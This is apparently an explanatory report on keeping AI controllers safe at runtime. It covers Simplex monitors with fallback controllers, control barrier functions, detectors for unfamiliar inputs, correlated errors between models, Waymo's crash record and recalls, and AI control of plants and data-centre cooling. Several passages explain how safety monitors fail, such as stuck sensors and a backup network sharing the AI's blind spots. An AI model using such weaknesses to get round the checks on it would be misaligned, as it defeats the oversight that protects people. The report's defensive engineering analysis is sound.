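If nobody can guarantee a limit on how long the AI takes to answer, engineers can design the system so that safety does not depend on the answer. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which combines the AI with a safety monitor and a fallback controller. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous machinery and to update control software while it was running.

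For a tank that must not overflow, each cycle might go like this:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as opening the inlet valve to 80%.
2. The safety monitor uses a model of the tank to predict the level if that action goes ahead.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still prevent an overflow from there.
4. If it could, the AI's command goes to the valve. If it could not, or if the AI has not answered in time, the fallback controller takes over and closes the valve.

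Only the monitor and the fallback controller then need a proven worst-case execution time, and both can be simple enough for engineers to find one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback controller can have a quite different function from the AI. For example, the AI might keep production as high as possible, while the fallback controller only stops the flow.

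The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller well before the tank is full. Suppose the tank overflows at 10 metres, and full flow raises the level by 2 centimetres a second. The fallback controller takes 20 seconds to close the valve, and since the flow falls steadily as it closes, the level rises another 20 centimetres. The monitor checks once a second, so the level can rise up to 2 centimetres between checks, and the gauge may read 5 centimetres too low. The monitor must switch when the gauge reads 9.73 metres. If it waited until 9.80, the tank could overflow even if the fallback controller worked perfectly.

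The fallback controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover, and the AI can work only inside the part of that region that engineers have certified. If they could prove only that the valve closes within 60 seconds, the switching point would drop to 9.33 metres and the AI would lose another 40 centimetres of the tank. With the original valve and half the flow, the AI could fill the tank to 9.84 metres.

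Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) apply this to path-following robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their monitor computes the safe region for the current conditions and chooses among several fallback controllers, which gives the AI more freedom. The robot stayed safe in tests with deliberately injected faults, which supports the design for those faults. However, a fault that invalidates the monitor's model of the robot could also invalidate the safe region.

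### Control barrier functions

Some monitors adjust the AI's commands instead of taking control away from it. They often use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the system is safely within its limits and zero at the boundary. The monitor allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. In each cycle, the monitor looks for the permitted action closest to the one the AI proposed.

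For the tank, h could be the distance between the gauge reading and 9.73 metres. With α set at 0.05 per second, the level may rise at the full 2 centimetres a second when it is 40 centimetres below that point. At 10 centimetres below, it may rise by only half a centimetre a second, and at the boundary it may not rise at all. The valve can close just fast enough to follow this curve, but with a larger α it would fall behind. Jäger and colleagues mention that such filters can also cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth between commands.

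The mathematical guarantee holds only if the gauge reads correctly. If the gauge sticks at 9 metres, the barrier function stays at 0.73 while the tank fills and overflows, so the monitor does not detect the danger.

Random errors in the gauge cause false alarms instead. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and the AI keeps the level at 9.67 metres, three standard deviations below the boundary. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from one second to the next, the reading will wrongly cross the boundary about five times an hour. Lowering the level by another 4 centimetres reduces this to about once in 40 days. Engineers can therefore reduce false alarms by leaving more of the tank unused, but this doesn't help if the gauge sticks.

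### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs try to estimate whether a street scene resembles the ones a network learned from, because no instrument measures this the way a gauge measures the level in a tank. One common method records how the network's internal units respond to the training images, then raises an alarm if the response to a new image differs too much.

Setting the alarm threshold is difficult because unfamiliar images are rare. A detector might catch 95% of them and raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary images. If a car's camera takes ten images a second and one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, that detector will correctly flag between three and four images an hour and wrongly flag about 360. If a fallback controller stopped the car at every alarm, the car would be unusable. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar images.

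Huang and colleagues' study contains small examples of both kinds of error, although they checked whole models rather than single images. They measured how much each model's successive plans disagreed and compared the result with a normal range from recordings of driving in four cities. On their own car, four of the five models were outside the range. Those four must have included at least two of the three models that later completed most or all of their trips, so the check would have rejected good models.

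The missed detection involved LTF, which the team retrained on 2,667 local samples. Its plans became more accurate on held-out test data, and neither of the monitors for harmful side effects raised an alarm. But with LTF steering, the car drifted out of its lane on both test drives. When a model steers, a small mistake changes what the camera sees next, so errors that look harmless in recorded data can build up on the road.

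### When stopping is not safe

The fallback controller for a tank can close the valve and wait, but a car on a motorway has no equivalent safe state. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* distinguishes fail-silent systems, which switch off or reset a faulty function, from fail-operational ones, which keep working, perhaps with reduced performance. Cruise control can be fail-silent because a driver can take over when it switches off. If nobody is driving, the fallback controller must be able to steer, brake and find somewhere to stop, so it needs its own working sensors, computer and power supply.

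The monitor also has to check that a fallback exists before it approves a manoeuvre. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes monitors that check whether a planned path could lead to a collision or leave the road, and whether a fallback is still possible. Before a car overtakes, for example, the monitor could require a stored plan for braking and returning to the original lane. The car follows this plan if the AI's next decision is late or unacceptable. Once the gap behind the car closes, the plan no longer works, and the monitor needs another before the car continues.

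Repeating the last command is much more dangerous. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, a driving model called SimLingo had 500 milliseconds to respond, and the car held its last command whenever the response was late. The car crashed on 80% to 90% of routes. In another test, the researchers froze the camera image for up to three seconds but let the models keep planning with current speed and position, and crash rates stayed close to normal. A car can use an old image for a short time if it keeps correcting its path, but it soon leaves the road if its steering stays fixed.

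The car in DrivingBench braked when a command expired, which was safe among cones at under 13 km/h. Claude Fable 5.1 never sent a new command before the old one expired, so the car repeatedly stopped and waited. In fast traffic, each of these stops would create a new danger. Some cars instead ask a person to take over, but this works only if the person is ready in time.

A mobile network has an easier fallback. If the AI doesn't allocate radio capacity within a thousandth of a second, a fixed rule can divide it equally among users. Some get a slower connection, but the network keeps running.

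### How often the AI needs its protection

An effective backup can encourage a plant's owner to let the AI operate closer to the limits, where output is often higher. This increases the number of times the protection has to work. As in the earlier example of the valve, an emergency shut-off system that fails once in 1,000 demands and has to act once in ten years allows one accident in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year. An AI controller that calls on the same system every month gives

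12 × 10⁻³ = 1.2 × 10⁻² a year,

or one in 83 years. The shut-off system has not changed, but the plant has become 120 times more dangerous. To restore the original rate, the shut-off system would have to fail no more than about once in 120,000 demands, which is stricter than the limit for SIL 4.

Monthly use also takes the shut-off system out of low-demand mode, which covers at most one demand a year. Engineers then have to use its rate of dangerous failures per hour, and they need to know why it fails. Suppose it fails only because the valve sticks, once in 500 years on average, and technicians find and repair the fault at a yearly test. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for six months on average, which gives the original failure probability of one in 1,000.

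With monthly demands, a stuck valve will nearly always cause an accident before the next test. The valve cannot cause accidents more often than it sticks, so the true rate is about one accident every 550 years, rather than one every 83. If the valve instead has a separate one in 1,000 chance of closing too slowly on each demand, one every 83 years is correct.

A safety monitor can reduce demands on the shut-off system. If the monitor and its fallback controller handle 99% of the AI's monthly excursions, the shut-off system has to act only about once in eight years, and the rate falls back to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the remaining 1% are not also the cases in which the shut-off system fails.

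### Whether the backup fails at the same time

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than independent failures would have produced. Some inputs were hard for everyone, and different programmers made similar mistakes on them.

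Separately trained AI models also tend to fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 15 language models answering multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so all 15 failed on about one question in 60. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

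Estimation tasks show a similar pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.83. A few extreme questions inflated that figure, but the correlation was still about 0.65 on measures that give those questions less weight. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation.

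Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with shared characteristics, but two models with no publicly known connection still gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The estimation study found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

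The designer of a monitor needs to know how often the second model is right when the first is wrong, and the rate of agreement between wrong answers leaves this out. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, which is the share of cases with at least one of two models wrong in which both give the same wrong answer. All these results come from written questions, and the errors of networks that process camera images or pressure readings could be more correlated or less.

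Even a modest correlation between the AI's failures and the monitor's can cancel most of the benefit of a second network. If the AI makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours and the monitor independently misses one error in 1,000, there is one accident in ten million hours. But if the monitor is a network that misses a tenth of the situations that mislead the AI, perhaps because both were trained on the same images, an error gets through once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

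A backup gives better protection if it works differently from the system it backs up. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures was software faults present in every identical copy, and the established defence was to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor for the same reason, and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. For a chemical reactor, a mechanical pressure switch is usually a better check on an AI controller than a second neural network, as long as one blocked pipe cannot disable both the switch and the AI's pressure sensor.

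## Operating records of driverless vehicles

Once driverless cars carry the public, researchers can count their crashes instead of predicting them. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the largest public record. Its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's Safety Impact dashboard, which compares the company's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

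Waymo had 0.01 crashes per million miles that killed or seriously injured someone, against 0.21 for human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.67 and 3.77. These are reductions of 95% and 82%. Together with the mileage, the dashboard's rates and percentages imply these numbers of crashes:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes, Waymo | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | All injury crashes, Waymo | All injury crashes expected of human drivers |
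|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1 | 10 | 52 | 180 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 2 | 33 | 55 | 553 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 10 | 58 | 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 4 | 11 | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 2 | 7 | 56 |
| All (rounded separately) | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 183 | 1,024 |

San Francisco accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because its benchmark is more than three times Phoenix's. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 73%.

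### The human benchmark

Waymo's researchers take their figures for human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

The human crash rates compared with Waymo's count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two ordinary cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both cars' miles are in the human total. When a Waymo collides with an ordinary car, only the Waymo's miles are in the company's total. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate as the human benchmark would make Waymo look worse than it is.

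The researchers then adjust for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for crashes that people never report to the police, which a federal study puts at 32% of the total. Since that leaves only 68% in police records, the adjustment multiplies the recorded rate by about 1.47. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, so any that go unreported make human drivers look safer than they are.

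A Waymo car has no driver to injure and sometimes no passengers, which lowers its injury count. Waymo replies that airbags go off even in an empty car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% less common.

The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver would be. Researchers cannot calculate a separate crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk. Insurance data do allow a comparison with people in newer cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models and 92% fewer than human drivers in all cars.

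### Three serious crashes

The 95% reduction is based on three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few events, chance could have changed the result noticeably. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the average number of crashes runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the average were 0.62, three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

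Dividing by the mileage gives 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%.

The interval does not account for errors in the count of serious crashes. Waymo relies on police reports to classify a crash as serious, and when it cannot get a report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

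The 183 injury crashes give a narrower interval for the reduction, 79% to 85%. Even without the correction for unreported crashes, the gap is too large to be due to chance. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets.

The improvement varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, while human drivers would have had 93. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared to 169, and these collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The dashboard does not include who was at fault, so it does not show how many of the 88 Waymo's software could have prevented.

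### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It counts fatal crashes as serious, so at most three of its confirmed serious crashes were fatal. If all three were, the rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate of 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If none were, the 95% upper limit on the rate would still be 1.1, because the record is just short of the 275 million miles that the calculation requires.

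The national death rate is also a rough comparison for city taxis, because it includes deaths on freeways and country roads. Waymo's total covers many versions of its software.

As indirect evidence, Waymo cites its own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest the cars would avoid many of the fatal crashes that people have, but the simulations cannot measure how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a person would have avoided.

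### Peer review and outside checks

Journal reviewers have examined Waymo's method, but on a much smaller record. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and Waymo was not significantly worse than people in any type of crash. Waymo's *New Study* (2025) presents the paper as the company's own research.

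The dashboard applies the same method to nearly five times as many miles and also shows a 96% reduction at intersections. But journal reviewers do not check each update, and Waymo sometimes changes what it reports. In September 2025, for example, it replaced a combined result for Phoenix and San Francisco with one for all locations except two cities with too few miles (Waymo, 2025).

Anyone can compare the dashboard's list of crashes with the reports that federal rules require from every operator. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. For *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate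 per mile was falling, although accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

These checks are only partly independent, because Waymo supplies the mileage. Quartz reports that critics want more outside evaluations, and that analysts also point to the small number of serious crashes and to the cars driving only on city roads mapped in advance.

Combining all the miles can also hide changes over time. According to the dashboard, Waymo's cars had 34 airbag crashes in their first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total is about 80, so the rate over the next 200 million miles was about 0.23 per million, about half the earlier rate. Better software could explain this, but so could a change in where the cars drive. A temporary deterioration would also be hard to see in the total. If one software version had tripled the rate of injury crashes for 18 million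 miles, roughly nine weeks of driving in late 2025, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.76 per million miles.

### School buses

In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The change introduced a dangerous fault, but the fault had no effect on the crash figures. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's software also has features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while children were getting on or off.

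Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company installed the new version widely in mid-September and dates the first known incident to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

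School districts counted more incidents. The Austin district had documented 19 by early December, and in one of them, NPR reports, a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, according to *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). If any of those six happened before the August change, it cannot have been the only cause.

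The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, until there was evidence that the fix worked. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo had at least four more violations in Austin between the update and late January 2026. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, put the total violations at 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta.

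*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo correctly stopped for a bus loading students and sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could not have prevented this, because the software had already stopped the car and it drove on only after the assistant's answer.

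Five other vehicles, all driven by people, also passed the bus that morning. Waymo says its cars are better than human drivers around school buses, and notes that Austin used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. But human drivers also meet far more buses, so a comparison requires the number of encounters as well as violations. Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country.

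The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January, and its preliminary report does not give a probable cause. The agency is also investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, causing minor injuries. The car was travelling at 17 mph when she ran into the road, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph before hitting her and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, but the 14 mph estimate comes from the company's own model.

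In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the school-bus fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

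Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The fault was widespread for about two months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. More incidents could therefore have occurred after the update even if fewer happened per week. Checking this requires the total number of incidents, which NHTSA's filing marks as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an account on a small news site.

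Waymo's reply covers only violations that led to a citation, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo could collect better evidence within weeks, because its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. About 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail less than once in a thousand encounters. Waymo would have to publish the number of encounters and let someone else check the recordings.

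The dashboard could not have shown this fault, because it records only crashes, not cases where a car drives past a bus without hitting anyone. Even some injuries would barely have changed the average. If each of the first 26 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, together they would be expected to cause 0.026 injury crashes, compared with 183 from all causes. A car can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still repeatedly fail in one situation that puts children at risk.

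### Construction zones on freeways

The dashboard excludes freeways, where Waymo has had a similar problem with closed lanes. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The following spring, several of its cars drove into construction zones, so it suspended the freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA said the software could allow a car to enter a closed zone and "continue driving at speed".

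The problem returned after Waymo made corrections and resumed service. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on the same freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. No one was hurt in the construction zones.

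Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, though it did not yet have a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed a second one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, after a car following an officer's directions had a collision when something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

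The two freeway recalls came within six months of each other, and both followed incidents on public roads. Testers could have simulated closed lanes beforehand, although real roadworks vary in their cones, signs and vehicles.

### When the fallback causes the problem

A car's fallback behaviour can cause harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. According to the recall report Cruise filed the next month, the software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over. The car dragged her about six metres as it did so.

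The car should have stayed still, but its software misjudged what had happened and made it pull over. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions because it clears the road. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

A fallback that is safe for one car can also fail when a whole fleet uses it at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the Waymo robotaxis that shut down that day among the company's software problems. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but sent so many requests at once that the responses were delayed, and the stopped cars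 added to the congestion.

An invented example shows how quickly requests for help can exceed what assistants can handle. Suppose 500 cars each need help every two hours, and ten assistants take two minutes per request. The cars make 250 requests an hour and the assistants can answer 300, so most cars wait only a short time. If a power cut makes each car need help after every 15 minutes of driving, the assistants can still answer only 300 requests an hour. Only 75 cars are then moving at any moment, while the other 425 wait or receive help. Each stop lasts almost an hour and a half.

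Human drivers also make mistakes during a power cut, but Waymo's cars all depend on the same ten people and run the same software. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall had the defect. The Poisson interval for serious crashes assumes that crashes occur independently, so it does not allow for a future update or power cut that makes hundreds of cars fail on the same day.

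### Tesla, Zoox and other operators

Waymo's results do not apply to other companies, whose cars use different software and sensors. Every operator must report its crashes to NHTSA, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven without a human driver. Waymo publishes this mileage voluntarily for each city.

Tesla began carrying passengers in driverless cars in Texas in 2025, and videos of its early trial showed some braking suddenly or driving on the wrong side of the road. The videos do not provide a failure rate. In September 2026, the company introduced the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and speakers at the launch called it safer than a human driver. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that about 1,000 Cybercabs met federal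 safety standards. The inquiry does not measure how well the vehicle drives.

Texas had 45 Cybercabs registered at the launch. If each drives an illustrative 50,000 miles a year, the fleet will cover 2.25 million miles annually. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, it would need to drive about 0.9 million miles without an injury crash to show that it matches human drivers, which would take five months. Showing the same for serious crashes would require about 18 million miles without one, which would take nearly eight years. A fleet of 1,000 could cover that distance in just over four months, but Strigini's objection to relying on large fleets would apply.

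Amazon's Zoox also builds taxis without a steering wheel. In August 2026, NHTSA gave it the first exemption to charge for rides in such vehicles, in Las Vegas. This lets Zoox build a commercial record there, but comparing that record with Waymo's would require the same definitions of a crash and a benchmark for Las Vegas streets.

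## Operating records of industrial plants and communications networks

Public records of AI controllers in plants and communications networks are much sparser than those of driverless taxis. The companies that use these controllers mostly announce successful projects, reporting the days of operation and the energy saved but rarely the number of failures. These companies also tend to give the AI less authority than a taxi's software has, so an error is less likely to cause harm, but the AI's own reliability is harder to judge.

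### How much authority AI has

An advisory system recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. A closed-loop system sends commands directly to the equipment, usually within limits that engineers have set. An AI with a safety function would decide when to shut down a dangerous process.

AI usually has an advisory role in Finland's industrial networks, which connect the machines and controllers in a factory. Timo Lindfors, who runs the IT company Advania's network business, told the Finnish electronics magazine ETN that he knew of no site in the country where AI changes such a network without human approval. Plant owners want to know what the AI proposes, why, and what could go wrong. Many critical plants already require a second expert to check a human engineer's changes. Lindfors wants the same check on the AI's changes, and wants a plan for undoing each change to be ready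 before the AI makes it. He would start with tasks whose effects people can contain and loosen the limits as the AI succeeds.

In Manufacturing Business Technology's *Why Safety and Reliability are Critical When Implementing AI*, the consultant Denrich Sananda distinguishes closed-loop control from advice because under closed-loop control the plant depends directly on the model's behaviour. He adds that advice can turn into control unnoticed if operators receive so many alerts that they approve them by reflex.

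Practitioners are most reluctant to give AI a safety function. At a panel discussion that ETN also covered, Rudy Sengupta of the automation company Emerson wanted the final safety decision to stay with a person or precisely specified fixed logic, not pass to an autonomous AI agent in its present form. Tamas Daranyi of the chipmaker Silicon Labs said an AI's output is never 100% certain, so engineers cannot base anti-lock brakes on it as they can on a conventional algorithm.

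Daranyi's reason is incomplete, because conventional protection isn't certain to work either. The advantage of fixed logic is that engineers can list every condition in which it should act, whereas they can't list every condition in which a large neural network will respond correctly. For example, if the rule is to stop charging a battery whenever a cell passes 60 °C, engineers know exactly when it should act and can test the sensor and the switch.

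These are the opinions of a few people in the industry, but the best-documented plants also have the AI adjust the process and let separate equipment or people overrule it.

### A chemical plant in Japan

In January 2022, an AI began to control part of a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. JSR, the materials company that owned the column, had been unable to automate two of its valves with conventional controls because rain, snow and sudden temperature changes disturbed the process. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat, and as little steam, as possible.

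Yokogawa (2022), which makes industrial control systems, reports that it trained the AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The program learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data, and engineers then checked its choices against past and live operating data. Next, operators entered the AI's recommended valve settings by hand before it took direct control. The plant kept its emergency shutdown equipment and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

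The AI ran for 35 days. Yokogawa and JSR reported that all the product met its specification and that "basically, no human intervention was required". JSR's rubber business became part of ENEOS Materials that April. After almost a year of further testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI. It reported that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and that "No problems were observed" while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. In Yokogawa's later customer account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff describe the AI as part of normal operations. It keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and they hope to narrow that to 2%.

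This is good evidence of capability, since the AI did a job that conventional automation could not do, through both summer and winter. It is much weaker evidence of reliability. By the three-over-λ rule, 840 hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per 280 hours, or about 12 days. A full year without a failure would support a claim of at most one every four months. Demonstrating 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the best rate that IEC lets engineers claim for an ordinary control system, would take 34 years without a failure on one column. Staff at the plant put the model's reliability at 100%, but no length of operation could establish that.

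Calculating even those modest limits requires a definition of failure and a count of failures, and Yokogawa published neither. During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa does not report whether anyone stopped it. A stop would be hard to interpret without knowing the reason, since the operator might have been nervous or might have prevented an accident.

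Staff said they were not worried about the AI because they could switch it off and return to normal control. But normal control of these two valves had meant constant manual adjustment, so the fallback depends on an operator who is free to take over and still knows how to adjust them.

Yokogawa also gives two accounts of which software was running. In 2023 it cited as a sign of robustness that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later customer account, a new, more stable version started running after the shutdown, in April 2022. If so, the 35-day record applies to a version the plant no longer uses, and failure-free hours must be counted again from April.

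### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google's data centres also moved from advice to closed-loop control. From 2016, an AI from Google's DeepMind laboratory recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, and in 2018 Google let the AI control the cooling directly at several sites.

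Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a loop that repeats every five minutes:

1. The AI, which runs on remote computers, collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperatures and energy use.
3. The AI discards actions that would break a safety limit or whose results it cannot predict confidently, then picks the one that uses the least energy.
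4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically goes to a neutral state, and conventional rules can take over. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Savings relative to past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

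Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable but do not report how often the local checks rejected a command, the automatic handover occurred or an operator intervened. Readers cannot infer those counts from the average energy saving, because an AI that handed over control for an hour every day could still save a great deal of energy during the other 23.

DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane Technologies published much more about a later version that cooled ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, and the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each change of controller and compared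 only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. Cooling used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. This comparison is fairer than Google's because the two controllers faced nearly the same conditions and Trane had tuned its controller beforehand.

The AI had to respect 59 limits on its own actions, such as the range of a temperature setting, and 24 limits on what happened as a result, such as the temperature of the water. It could always obey the first group by discarding forbidden actions. The second group required a prediction, so several networks each predicted the result of an action. If their average prediction was μ, their disagreement (measured as a standard deviation) was σ and the limit was u, the AI kept only actions for which

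μ + ασ ≤ u,

where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7 °C, and the networks predict 6.6 °C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. With α = 1, the cautious estimate is 6.9 °C and the action stays on the list. With α = 2, the estimate is 7.2 °C and the AI discards it.

This only works if the networks disagree when they are wrong, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. For example, Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on a conventional controller's records often ignored the settings and predicted the results from the weather and other conditions alone, because the controller had nearly always chosen the same settings. These predictions were accurate on past data but useless for choosing a new setting. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as an engineer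 would expect.

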